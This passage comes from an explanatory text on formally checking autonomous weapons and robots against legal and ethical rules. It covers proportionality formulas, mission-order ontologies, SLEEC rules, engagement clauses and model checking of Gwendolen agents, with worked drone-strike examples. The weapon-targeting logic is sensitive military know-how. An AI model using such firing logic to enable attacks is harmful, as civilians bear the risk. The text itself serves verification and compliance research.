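The meaning of p also depends on the scoring scales. If an officer scores the truck at 9 instead of 6, the ratio for the missile falls from 0.20 to 0.13, and the attack passes even with p at 0.15. Raising the score has the same effect as loosening the limit, but a lawyer who reviews only the limit will not see the change.

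Expected values can also hide rare disasters. An attack certain to kill one civilian and an attack with a 1% chance of killing a hundred both have an expected harm of 1. Zurek and colleagues suggest that the system could ignore extremely unlikely results if it needs to save computing time. With a 2% cut-off, the second attack's expected harm would drop to zero, and the attack would pass the proportionality test whatever the value of p.

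### Wrong formulas and correct proofs

The 2023 paper rewrites the tests using a score for civilian wellbeing, Civ, which goes down as harm goes up. It prints the proportionality test like this:

MA ≤ p × Civ

With this formula, an attack passes if its military advantage is low enough, which reverses the rule. This is probably a slip, since the paper describes the rule correctly in words, but it shows what a wrong specification can do. If Civ is 1 / IH and p is set at 8 for this version of the formula, the missile attack on the truck passes, because 6 is less than 8 / 1.2, or about 6.7. If the truck turns out to be carrying a general and the advantage rises to 9, the same attack fails. An attack with an advantage of only 1 and five expected deaths passes, because 1 is less than 8 / 5.

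A model checker would not detect this error. It could correctly prove that the weapon never fires unless the proportionality test has passed, even though the test itself is wrong. To expose the error, somebody has to state a property that does not depend on the formula. One such property is that more military advantage, with the same civilian harm, must never make a lawful attack unlawful. The truck with the general in it is a counterexample. Lawyers can also write test cases whose answers they already know and compare the program's results with theirs.

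Smaller differences between the law and the formulas also matter. Article 57(3) applies to targets with a "similar" advantage, which the earlier paper writes as "approximately equal". The 2023 version requires the two scores to be exactly equal. If one target scores 6.0 and another 6.1, the test no longer compares them, so the more harmful one passes.

Combining the tests can also block attacks that the law might allow. In the truck example, suppose the commander requires an advantage of at least 5 and p is 0.25. The evening attack fails the commander's requirement. The immediate missile attack meets it but fails the test for minimising harm, because the evening attack has a lower ratio. The bomb fails both minimisation and proportionality. The system therefore finds no permissible attack, even though the missile is the least harmful attack that meets the commander's requirement. Kwik and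 colleagues point out that the law lets a commander reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. The programmer could fix this by applying the commander's minimum first and comparing harm only among the remaining attacks.

That error leads to restraint, whereas the reversed inequality leads to unlawful killing. A checker would pass both programs if the only property it checked was that the weapon obeys the five tests.

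### Naval orders checked before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School in California has focused on mission orders, which planners can check as a whole before a robot sets off. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes the method, which was part of a project funded by the arms manufacturer Raytheon.

The school's experience with underwater robots shaped the design. Its first, Phoenix, went to sea in the 1990s with a logic program that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning. The researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they restricted mission control to a finite number of states. They could then check every possible outcome and prove that each mission did what they intended. Neither robot had ethical constraints in its software.

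When the group began to add such constraints, it found that success and failure were not enough to describe how a task can end, so it added a third outcome, the exception, for cases where the robot has violated a constraint or is about to. The orders specify what happens after each outcome. For example, if the launch succeeds, the robot goes on to the next task. If it fails, the robot tries to find and fix the fault. If there is an exception, the robot holds and waits for instructions.

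If no task repeats, a mission of eight tasks with three outcomes each has at most 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, sequences of outcomes, and a computer can easily try them all. Missions at sea often repeat tasks, such as sweeping an area until the robot finds something, so each loop needs a condition that ends it. That could be a maximum number of sweeps, a deadline or a low battery.

Planners draw the mission as a flow diagram, then write it in a command language designed for unmanned vehicles. They attach constraints to the tasks, such as a safe zone, a period in which the robot may act, or a requirement for human permission. Software converts the orders into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relationships between them. The ontology stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "task 5, has constraint, human authorisation".

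A reasoning program can then look for contradictions. If the ontology states that every lethal task needs human authorisation and the orders describe a lethal task as exempt, the program reports the conflict.

Missing constraints are harder to find this way, because the ontology language treats an unstated fact as unknown rather than false. If the orders leave out the authorisation for task 5, there is no contradiction to report. Planners therefore also use queries. One query might list every lethal task without an authorisation constraint. Any task on the list needs correcting, but an omission goes undetected if nobody thought to look for it.

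After the orders pass these checks, planners run them in a simulator. Brutzman and colleagues also expect a human commander to read and approve the orders. They argue that if a commander cannot understand an order well enough to approve it, the order probably needs rewriting anyway.

### From a sailor overboard to a decoy on a hospital ship

The group applied the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty. In the first, a robot finds a sailor who has fallen overboard and stays close until rescuers arrive. The ship is nearby, so a person can take over at any moment. In the second, a robot tracks a lifeboat over the horizon, where it may lose contact and must follow instructions its commander gave in advance.

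In the third mission, pirates in small boats are chasing a merchant ship, and an armed robot has to catch up with them, warn them and attack if they persist. A human commander must confirm that the boats are hostile and order any use of lethal force. The robot may run low on fuel or ammunition, so the planners have to decide beforehand whether it should then keep fighting or stay in reserve.

In the fourth mission, an adversary has hidden a transmitter on a hospital ship so that the ship gives off a warship's radio signals. Brutzman and colleagues compare two sets of orders for a robot that detects the signals. Under the first, the robot senses a threat and immediately counterattacks the hospital ship, which they call a war crime. Under the second, the robot must first compare the signal with other information and get human permission. Permission does not come, so the robot reports the threat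 and searches for the real attacker.

This last case is useful because the rule prevents harm despite a misleading sensor reading, by requiring evidence from another source. But the better outcome depends on how the group wrote the orders, and the scenario assumes that the person in charge recognizes the trick. An officer who believed the signal could give permission, and the robot would then attack without violating any constraint.

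Brutzman and colleagues conclude that planners can write coherent mission orders in this form and check them for consistency. One practical lesson was that missions with loops need points at which a human decides whether to continue, or the robot may get stuck. They do not identify a specific contradiction or omission that the checks caught in their conclusions, so the project offers little evidence of how many mistakes the method would find in real orders.

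They list two steps as future work. One is to automatically test every possible sequence of choices in all the missions, which would extend the exhaustive approach used for Aries to orders with lethal force. The other is to define constraints in the ontology more precisely. Both are important because the constraints are the part of the orders that restrain the weapon.

### Rules with exceptions

One planner may write the orders for a single mission, but many people contribute to a weapon's standing rules. Lawyers, commanders and engineers may each add exceptions without seeing how these affect the other rules. Computer scientists at the University of York and elsewhere designed SLEEC, a rule language that makes such exceptions explicit. The name stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express.

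A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response and often a time limit, followed by any exceptions. In a common example, a care robot opens the curtains when its user asks but refuses if the user is undressed. That exception has its own exception, which makes the robot open the curtains if the user is very distressed.

The developers' examples are civilian, but rules for the imagined drone could take the same form:

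- **Rule A:** when the drone identifies a convoy, it strikes within 2 minutes, unless a hospital is near.
- **Rule B:** when the drone identifies a convoy and civilians are near, it does not strike within 10 minutes.
- **Rule C:** when the drone identifies a convoy and civilians are near, it does not strike within 5 minutes.

Rules A and B conflict when there are civilians near the convoy but no hospital, because rule A requires a strike within two minutes and rule B forbids one for ten minutes. To find such cases, software translates each rule into a small process whose steps include the passing of time. It runs two processes together, and a model checker searches for a situation in which they cannot both continue. The rule writers can see from that situation which exception is missing. Here, they could add "or civilians are near" to the exception in rule A.

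The question would not have come up in Arkin's format, where a prohibition always overrides an obligation. This default is safe, but it can hide a disagreement between two authors about what the weapon should do.

Rule C is redundant because any drone that obeys rule B also obeys rule C. This does no harm by itself, but it can mislead a lawyer who later shortens the five minutes in rule C to three. The lawyer will believe that the drone's behaviour has changed, although rule B still makes it wait for ten. Redundancy can also suggest that the author of rule C meant something else, such as a different kind of target.

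A set of rules can be free of conflict and redundancy and still leave something out. None of these three rules mentions ambulances. A later tool for the language lets people list outcomes that worry them and searches for behaviour that obeys every rule but leads to one of those outcomes. If somebody lists "the drone strikes a convoy with an ambulance beside it", the tool will find that the rules allow this when the drone believes no hospital or civilians are near. As with the naval queries, a person has to think of the ambulance first. These checks take place before a robot is deployed, but other researchers use SLEEC rules to control a robot while it is running.

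### Rules of engagement as executable clauses

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed legal instruments that deal with vague legal language differently. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, software would execute parts of the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. A planner would write the plan in the usual military format and attach a clause to a paragraph. The clause would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice that must be given. A legal officer would review the documents, and they would take effect when the commander approved them.

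A component called the legal interlock compares each proposed act with the clauses before the weapon can carry it out. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a named person or pass it to a central system that has more information. Commanders could require that the commander and the legal officer both approve certain kinds of attack before the weapon fires. A chip inside the weapon would enforce the most important clauses without a radio link. The weapon's authority to act would end at the time or place limits set in the plan.

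The clause does not have to define the legal standard in the paragraph it belongs to. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that must act "as a good agent" when buying cinema tickets. The attached clause requires the agent to call home five times a day for instructions and to buy nothing if nobody answers. Software can check these requirements, even though they do not define a good agent.

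For a weapon, a planner might keep the paragraph "do not cause excessive harm to civilians" and attach a clause that forbids weapon release when the drone detects more than two civilians within 50 metres. The clause determines what the drone may do in flight. In a later dispute, the paragraph's wording takes precedence by default, so a court could still find that a strike that satisfied the clause was disproportionate. The method does not define "excessive" as "more than two", so proving that the drone obeys the clause does not prove that its strikes are proportionate.

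The plan can name an evaluator, which could be a person, an AI model or both, to judge acts against the paragraph itself. If an act satisfies the clause but seems to violate the paragraph, the evaluator would refer it to a responsible person. A weapon without a radio link cannot reach that person in time, so its planners would have to decide in advance whether it should hold fire.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that software will not be bound by anything the clauses omit. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system pursuing an incomplete goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. A drone that searches for the greatest military advantage while staying at least 200 metres from hospitals may well strike at 201 metres, because nothing in its rules makes 201 metres worse than 500.

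Most of the work on lethal weapons remains to be done. The worked example is a search-and-rescue drone flying over mountains in a fictional exercise, and a separate paper will apply the architecture to lethal weapons. The architecture still lacks an account of the attacks it must withstand and a formal specification of how its verdicts work, which a model checker would need. The commander and the legal officer still make the judgements about distinction and proportionality.

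### Can anyone fix a legal standard in advance?

Many legal scholars doubt that software can apply the main rules on targeting. They argue that whether harm is excessive depends on circumstances nobody can list beforehand, so any number or clause written before the mission will be wrong in some cases. The truck example supports them, because no value of p is right for every market, truck and stage of a war.

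Zurek and colleagues reply that a commander does not have to delegate every test to the machine. Each test has its own module, so a commander could judge distinction and proportionality personally and let a drone decide only how to minimise harm. The drone would receive a target and a set of approved ways to attack it, and would choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. A model checker could then verify that the drone never chooses an attack outside that set. This property does not involve proportionality, so it does not depend on a value for p. The commander remains legally responsible for the attack, whichever tests the machine performs.

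Alternatively, a commander could estimate the scores for advantage and harm, and software could apply the formulas to compare them. Zurek and colleagues regard fully automatic scoring as much more controversial, even though people would still influence it by writing the scoring formula or labelling the training examples. They leave open whether this indirect influence amounts to human control.

Both replies work best when the commander's judgement is recent. A commander who approves the attack on the truck at six in the morning is thinking of an empty market. By nine the market may be full, which is why stages 4 and 5 of the targeting cycle repeat the earlier tests until the weapon is released. If the drone has no radio link by then, the commander cannot repeat them.

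The commander can, however, write down what the approval assumed. It might hold only until eight o'clock, only while the truck stays where it is, and only if the drone sees nobody in the market. If any of these conditions fails, the drone has to hold fire:

□(release → (B before_eight ∧ B truck_in_place ∧ B market_empty))

Under this rule, a person judges whether the harm would be excessive, and the machine checks three conditions. It needs only a clock to check the first, but the other two depend on the perception layer. If that layer fails to detect the people setting up their stalls, the drone will attack with an approval that no longer applies.

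## Model checking a decision-making agent

The rule for the truck beside the market allows the drone to fire only while it holds three beliefs. But its program also has to steer, aim and answer messages, and its percepts can change in the meantime, so a programmer may copy the rule correctly and still build a drone that breaks it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to look for such mistakes. A model checker runs the decision layer by itself on every combination of percepts it could receive, to try to prove that the layer never chooses anything it believes to be bad.

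### From "always not bad" to "always believes not bad"

A traditional safety property has the form □¬bad, which means that something bad never happens. If the bad event is a missile hitting a hospital, the proof needs a model of the missile, the hospital, the wind and anything else that affects where the missile lands. Dennis and colleagues remove the need for a model of the outside world by checking what the agent believes. They replace □¬bad with □B ¬bad, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, and ◇good with ◇B good, which means that the agent eventually believes that something good is happening.

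The new property is much weaker. A drone that hits a hospital missing from its map violates □¬bad but satisfies □B ¬bad. Dennis and colleagues accept this and state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its external effects. *Verifying autonomous systems* defends a robot that misses a buried survivor by comparing it with people, whom we judge by how well they use the information they have. The method also separates acting without a belief that the action is dangerous from acting despite that belief. These failures look the same from outside, but only the second is a fault in the decision layer.

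Dennis and colleagues explain □B ¬bad in English as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula for that is □¬B bad. The two formulas differ when the agent has no belief either way, like the drone over a district missing from its map. Their property language also allows B only in front of a simple positive statement, so a programmer cannot write B ¬hospital_near directly. To get the stricter rule, the programmer has to define a separate percept, such as area_clear, and require □(release → B area_clear). The perception layer must then report that it has looked and found no hospital before the agent releases a weapon.

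### Every combination of percepts

The analyst first lists the percepts that the agent can receive. In a satellite project that Dennis and colleagues verified, a separate program turned continuous readings, such as fuel pressure, into statements such as "thruster x is broken". They got the list of percepts from that program's code and the possible messages between satellites from the senders' code.

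Next, the analyst replaces the sensors with a small test environment that generates a new random set of percepts each time the agent acts. In an ordinary run, the agent would get only one set each time, but the model checker explores every possible random choice, so it tries every set.

To limit the number of branches, Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time and that percepts change only when the agent acts. The checker therefore never tests cases where a new percept arrives while the agent is reasoning.

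A proof about an agent's beliefs can still lead to a conclusion about the world if it is combined with assumptions about the world. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. The model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. This doesn't mean that the robot finds anyone. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the robot detects a person exactly when both are in the same square, that it is always right about its own position, and that the person stays still. From these assumptions and the checked property, a theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could move into a square that the robot has already searched.

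The same reasoning for the imagined drone takes three lines:

1. □(release → ¬B hospital_near)
2. □(hospital_near → B hospital_near)
3. □(release → ¬hospital_near)

The model checker proves the first line. The second is an assumption about the perception layer, namely that whenever a hospital is near, the drone believes so. Together they imply the third line, which is about real hospitals. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in stating the assumption explicitly in the argument. In a detailed model of the world, it would be hidden in the code, where a lawyer or commander would be unlikely to find it.

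### Checking the program itself

Many model checkers check a simplified copy of the program, called a model, which somebody writes in a special language. SPIN, for example, reads models written in Promela. If the model behaves differently from the program, the proof may hold only for the model.

Program model checkers run the program itself. NASA's Java PathFinder is a modified version of the software that executes Java programs. Wherever execution can branch, it saves the program's state, follows one branch, and then returns to that state to follow the next. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to BDI agents. Its property language has the usual temporal operators, plus operators for an agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A).

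Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification. A Gwendolen plan has three parts:

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger of a Gwendolen plan is an event, such as a new goal or belief. The guard lists the beliefs the agent must hold or lack, and the body lists what the agent then does. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so the model checker AJPF can run an agent directly.

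*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) recommends this combination because AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation. The checking happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down. But the benefit depends on the machine running the Gwendolen program. A manufacturer whose weapon already runs on compiled code in another language would have to rewrite its decision layer or go back to checking a copy. The test environment is also still a model written by a person.

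Checking an agent program is also slower than checking a Promela model. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues built a simple controller for an unmanned aircraft in both forms and checked three aviation rules on each. SPIN needed milliseconds per rule for the Promela model, while AJPF needed minutes or hours for the Gwendolen agent.

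### Five percepts and a surrender

Suppose the imagined drone's agent receives five yes-or-no percepts about an enemy vehicle:

- **authorised:** a commander has authorised the attack
- **in_zone:** the vehicle is inside the permitted zone
- **military:** the vehicle is a military vehicle
- **protected_near:** a hospital or other protected site is near
- **surrendered:** the crew has surrendered

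The drone may fire only if it believes the first three and does not believe either of the last two. In slightly simplified Gwendolen, a programmer might write two plans:

```
+!engage : {B authorised, B in_zone, B military,
            ~B protected_near, ~B surrendered}  <-  aim, +aimed;

+aimed   : {True}  <-  release;
```

The first plan starts when the agent acquires the goal "engage". The symbol ~B means that the agent lacks a belief. If the plan's guard is satisfied, the drone aims and adds the belief that it has aimed, which triggers the second plan. The second plan's guard is True, which sets no conditions, so the drone fires.

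Five yes-or-no percepts have 32 possible combinations, and only one permits an attack. A programmer who tested all 32 and kept the percepts constant during each test would find no fault, because the drone would fire only in the permitted case.

But aiming takes time, and new percepts arrive while the drone aims. Over two steps there are 1,024 (32 × 32) sequences of percept combinations. In 992 of them, the first combination forbids an attack and the drone never aims. In the other 32, it aims and then fires, whatever the second combination is. The rules still permit the attack at the moment of firing in only one of these 32 sequences. In 16 of the others, the crew has surrendered by then.

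The property □(release → ¬B surrendered) exposes the mistake, and the model checker returns a counterexample like this one:

| Step | authorised | in_zone | military | protected_near | surrendered | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | aims |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | **yes** | fires |

The agent fired even though it held the belief that the crew had surrendered, so better sensors would not have helped. The programmer repairs the program by copying the guard of the first plan into the second and adding a plan that cancels the attack if any condition fails. Now only one of the 1,024 sequences ends in a shot. The model checker continues past two steps until every branch has ended or returned to a state it has already examined, so its result also covers a drone that aims, cancels and aims again many times.

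The proof still doesn't cover a surrender at every possible moment. The checker found the mistake because aiming is an action, and percepts change only when the agent acts. If the repaired program spent half a second calculating between its last check and the release, a test environment like the one for the satellites would never try a surrender during that time. The crew could also surrender while the missile is in the air. AJPF's operator A stays true for as long as the named action is the agent's most recent one, so a surrender after the shot could make □(A release → ¬B surrendered) fail. Whoever writes the property has to decide whether that counts as a violation. Perhaps it should count if the missile can still turn away.

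### A weapon that never fires

If the programmer deletes the second plan, the drone aims but never fires. It then vacuously satisfies □(release → ¬B surrendered) and every other prohibition on firing, because a statement of the form "if it fires, then …" is true whenever the drone doesn't fire.

A spelling mistake can easily make an agent satisfy all its prohibitions only because it never fires. Suppose the perception layer sends "authorised" and the guard on the firing plan is spelled "authorized". The agent never receives the belief it needs to fire, so the checker reports that all the prohibitions hold, even though the weapon is useless. Worse, a programmer may later correct the spelling, decide that such a small change needs no new check, and release a program whose firing plan nobody has verified.

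A simple safeguard is to run the checker on a property that should be false. For a working weapon, □¬release should fail, and the counterexample will be a run in which the drone fires. A lawyer can read that run and confirm that the attack is lawful. Percepts can be tested the same way. If the checker proves □¬B surrendered, the test environment never supplied a surrender, so the proof about surrenders is vacuous.

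The commander may also want a guarantee that the drone will fire when it should. With "permitted" as shorthand for the five conditions together, the property is:

□((G engage ∧ □permitted) → ◇release)

If the drone has the goal of engaging and the conditions hold from then on, it eventually fires. The inner □ is necessary because the checker also explores runs in which the conditions repeatedly start and stop holding, and the drone may never have a chance to fire in those runs. This property requires the drone to fire instead of only permitting it, much like the obligations in Arkin's governor. If the commander wants the drone to be free to hold fire, it is enough to check that □¬release fails.

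Other properties cover what happens afterwards. As in Arkin's algorithm, the drone should report a surrender: □(B surrendered → ◇B surrender_reported). Once it believes the target is destroyed, it should permanently drop the goal of attacking: □(B target_destroyed → ◇□¬G engage). Webster's group included a similar requirement for civil aircraft, that the agent stop pursuing a mission it has completed. A human pilot would hardly need to be told this, but the group remarked that it can't be taken for granted in an autonomous system.

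### The Rules of the Air

That requirement comes from the group's work on the Rules of the Air, the British regulations on when pilots must give way, how low they may fly and when they need permission to move. These rules are a good stand-in for rules of engagement because people wrote them for other people, they run to about 15,000 words, and they can conflict with one another.

The first study covered three of these rules. Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. The first two rules can conflict if something approaches head-on near an aerodrome, so the SPIN version of the left-turn rule applies only when nothing is approaching.

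Webster and colleagues then planted an error in the Gwendolen agent, which had 44 plans. They stopped the agent from prioritising collision avoidance over following the route, so the aircraft would begin a right turn to avoid an object and then turn left to navigate. AJPF detected the error when it checked the head-on rule.

They also made the agent more flexible. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a sensible pilot would turn left as well. The new agent did this, so it no longer satisfied the property that it always turns right. The group rewrote the property to cover three cases, in which the other aircraft is about to turn right, is about to turn left, or gives no sign of either, and the agent satisfied all three. They defend the change as airmanship, the good judgement that aviation expects of pilots beyond the written rules. The change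 may well be sensible, but it shows that an engineer can respond to a failed proof by either correcting the program or rewriting the rule, and in a weapon an engineer should not make that choice alone.

A larger study followed, Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. It has 23 numbered properties. Seven come from the Rules of the Air, and one of these returns later in a numerical version. The rest describe airmanship and draw on interviews with experts. Here are some of them, with the formulas slightly shortened:

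| Requirement | Property |
|---|---|
| Avoid other aircraft | □(B intruder → ◇B emergency_avoid) |
| Do not taxi without clearance | □(B taxiing → B taxi_clearance) |
| Pay attention to the fuel level | □◇B fuel_polled |
| Check fuel before taxiing | □(A start_taxi_route → B fuel_level_known) |
| Change route when airspace closes | □(B closure_notice → ◇B diverted) |

In the third row, □◇ means that the agent polls the fuel system repeatedly for as long as it runs.

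The first row stands for three rules in the study: to turn right when aircraft meet head-on, to take all possible measures against a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to others. All three became the same formula because the agent can respond to an intruder only by switching to its emergency phase. A different program then plans a route to the right, and the flight controls follow it. The proof assumes that both work. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that switched to the emergency phase an hour later would still satisfy "eventually".

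The taxiing formula has a different gap. It compares two beliefs, so it would not detect an aircraft that started to move before recording that it was taxiing. The fuel check in the fourth row avoids this by referring to the agent's command. An engagement rule should likewise refer to the release command, because a weapon's record that it has fired may come too late.

Webster and colleagues assumed for these checks that the aircraft's sensors were accurate. A proof about the agent's beliefs doesn't need that assumption, but without it the proof isn't evidence that the aircraft would obey rules about real aeroplanes and real fuel.

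### An error that the simulated flights missed

Most of the properties held the first time. One that failed required the agent to eventually delete each fuel reading, so that old readings would not pile up. AJPF found a violation after 28 states and 5 minutes 41 seconds.

The agent requested its fuel level at three points: before taxiing out, before the approach and after landing. It deleted the reading after the last two requests but not after the first, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route using the wrong one. The group added one deletion to one plan and ran the checker again, which explored 365 states in just under two hours and found no error. The second run took longer because a checker can stop at the first violation but has to examine every reachable state to report that there is none.

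The group's earlier tests of the agent in a detailed flight simulator had missed the mistake because the simulated aircraft always had plenty of fuel. This is good evidence for the method, since it found an error that the group had not planted and that testing had missed. The equivalent in a weapon would be an old "no hospital near" record that stays in memory after the drone has flown to the next district.

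Similarly, the satellite project's programmers had tested their agent in simulation and on physical test satellites before they used the model checker. The checker still found situations that the plans didn't cover, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre. *Verifying autonomous systems* reports another bug that made a satellite try to go to two places at once when a new order arrived during a repair. A drone could easily face the same situation if a commander changed the target while the drone was recovering from a fault.

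### Rules about distances

One Rule of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The first version of the property for this rule relies on a yes-or-no sensor alert. To check the distance itself, Webster and colleagues wrote a test environment that tracked the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft on a collision course. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the agent stayed more than 500 feet from the other aircraft every time.

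They then compared this environment with the flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the environment but only 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly while the simulated one needed time to turn. With a realistic turning rate, the closest approach in the environment fell to 929 feet, and the agent still passed the check. The remaining difference of 109 feet doesn't matter for a 500-foot rule. But under a 1,000-foot rule, model checking with instant turns would have proved compliance at that sensor range for an aircraft that broke the rule in the simulator.

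More detail also made the check less general. The yes-or-no version covers every pattern of alerts, whatever causes them, whereas the detailed version covers one intruder on one course, with different sensor ranges. A modeller faces the same choice with a rule against attacking within 200 metres of a hospital. The checker can treat "hospital within 200 metres" as a percept and try it as both true and false at every step, or it can calculate the distance in a limited number of imagined scenes. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environments with different amounts of detail.

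### How the state space grows

Each additional yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations at a step, and each additional step multiplies the number of sequences again.

| Yes-or-no percepts | Combinations at one step | Sequences over two steps | Sequences over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.1 billion |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion | about 35 trillion |

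A drone that follows three vehicles, with five percepts for each, is already in the last row. But many sequences lead to the same state. If the drone cancels an attack and clears its memory, the reason no longer matters, so the checker has to continue from that point only once. The number of states therefore grows more slowly than the number of sequences, but it can still become unmanageable.

The satellite results give an idea of the scale. Dennis and colleagues ran these checks on a dual-core laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The rows cover different properties, so they are only roughly comparable.

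| Situation | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| One satellite, three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
| Leader directs four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes 6 seconds |
| Leader changes the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes 21 seconds |

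The checking time is not proportional to the number of states. The last check took almost as long as the one with 16,609 states because some states require much more logical deduction to generate. A faster computer shortens the checks but doesn't change the doubling.

Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving things out of the model, but each omission narrows what the proof covers. For the property in the second row, Dennis and colleagues wanted to include failures in all three thrusters, but the problem became too large to construct in reasonable time, so they proved the property for failures in only one. They publish a list of the percepts they supplied, so readers can see what is missing.

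Another way is to exclude combinations that make no sense. Dennis and colleagues, however, kept even the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time when they checked a car's cruise control, since a faulty sensor could report both. There is a strong reason to be just as cautious with a weapon, because two classifiers looking at the same vehicle might well identify it as an army truck and an ambulance.

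A third way is to check each agent separately. The leader's results depend on the assumption that every follower that receives an order eventually reports back, and the followers' behavior is checked separately. This keeps each problem small, but somebody has to check that the assumptions are compatible. The satellite study leaves out lost and forged messages, which would matter a great deal for drones under electronic attack.

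Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, write that learned systems usually scale better than explicit rules, although rules are easier to verify. They also note that some known techniques could already solve practical problems but are not in regular use. Their report came out of a 2024 workshop of about 30 specialists.

### A verified stop button

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a verified agent much as Arkin wanted to use the ethical governor, as a separate component that can overrule a complicated controller. The paper attaches a Gwendolen agent to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot. The agent's only plan is to send a stop command and add the belief "stopped" when it receives the percept "too_close". A small program called the interceptor sits between the navigation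 software and the wheels, and replaces all movement commands with zero speed on the agent's command.

The original requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. AJPF cannot express explicit time limits, so the verified property became:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that "immediately" has become "eventually". For a weapon, this would make it impossible to prove that the drone cancels an attack within two seconds of a surrender.

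The belief "stopped" is also weak evidence that the robot has stopped, because the agent adds it right after sending the command, without checking the wheels. The test environment printed in the paper generates "stopped" at random and doesn't generate "too_close". If the complete environment doesn't generate "too_close" either, the property is vacuously true, and the proof doesn't verify the agent's only plan. An attempt to prove □¬B too_close would show whether this is the case.

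The interceptor matters as much as the agent because it is what blocks commands. Benjumea and colleagues verified its logic with Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool. They proved that after a stop request it passes on only zero speed, and that otherwise it leaves commands unchanged. However, the proof covers a version they rewrote in Dafny rather than the Python program that runs on the robot, whereas the project checked the agent's program itself.

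They also tested the whole system. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path during its mission, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the agent had to step in often, even after they adjusted the navigation software to keep further from obstacles. They point out that stopping isn't always safe, for example if the robot stops beside a hazard. Holding fire is a simpler fallback for a weapon, although it may leave friendly troops without the protection they were counting on.

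### From aircraft rules to engagement rules

These studies concern satellites, civil aircraft and inspection robots. *Verifying autonomous systems* mentions Arkin's work only in raising the future question of whether and how the method could incorporate approaches like his. Rules of engagement are often secret, so a military that had checked its own might not publish the results.

The rule-based part of Arkin's governor would suit the method. The assertions on the evidence blackboard could serve as the list of percepts, and a programmer could write the permission to fire as the guard of a Gwendolen plan. Checking the search over release positions would require the same choice between generality and detail as checking the 500-foot rule.

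The people who can override the governor could be part of the check too. If each of the two authorisations is a percept, the checker will try every case in which one arrives, both arrive, or one arrives and its sender then withdraws it. The property would be:

□(release → (¬B prohibited ∨ (B first_override ∧ B second_override)))

Here "prohibited" means that at least one prohibition is true. A program that stores the first authorisation and does not delete it after the mission would fail this check if the property treated a withdrawn authorisation as absent. The property would need a further percept for the withdrawal, because the stored belief alone would still satisfy the formula. The programmer of the aircraft agent made the same kind of mistake with the fuel reading.

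## Verifying agents that weigh harms or switch between rules

A program can always obey a rule against firing at a surrendered crew by holding fire. But suppose the imagined drone loses its engine over a town with a missile still on board. It can glide to a sports field where people are playing, a main road or a warehouse roof. If its orders forbid it to endanger people, block roads or damage buildings, every option breaks a rule, and the drone will come down somewhere even if the program does nothing. A model checker will find a violation whichever landing place the programmer picks.

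An engineer can still prove that the drone chooses the least bad option under a ranking of violations set beforehand. The ranking might treat harm to people as the worst violation and damage to buildings as the least bad. The engineer would then prove that the drone lands on the warehouse only if no available landing place ranks better. People who disagree about the ranking can agree on whether the program follows it.

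### Plans labelled with the rules they break

ETHAN, an extension of the agent language Gwendolen, makes comparisons of this kind for unmanned civil aircraft. In normal flight the agent uses its ordinary plans, which its designers assume have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the one it tried has failed, the agent requests new plans from a separate planning program. That program labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent carries out the plan with the least serious violations.

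The general ranking, from least to most serious, is damage to property, damage to the aircraft, harm to animals and harm to people. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that the same movement can violate a concern in one situation and not in another. Moving ten metres left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. The programmer therefore lists the concrete outcomes separately for each phase of flight and gives each one a rank.

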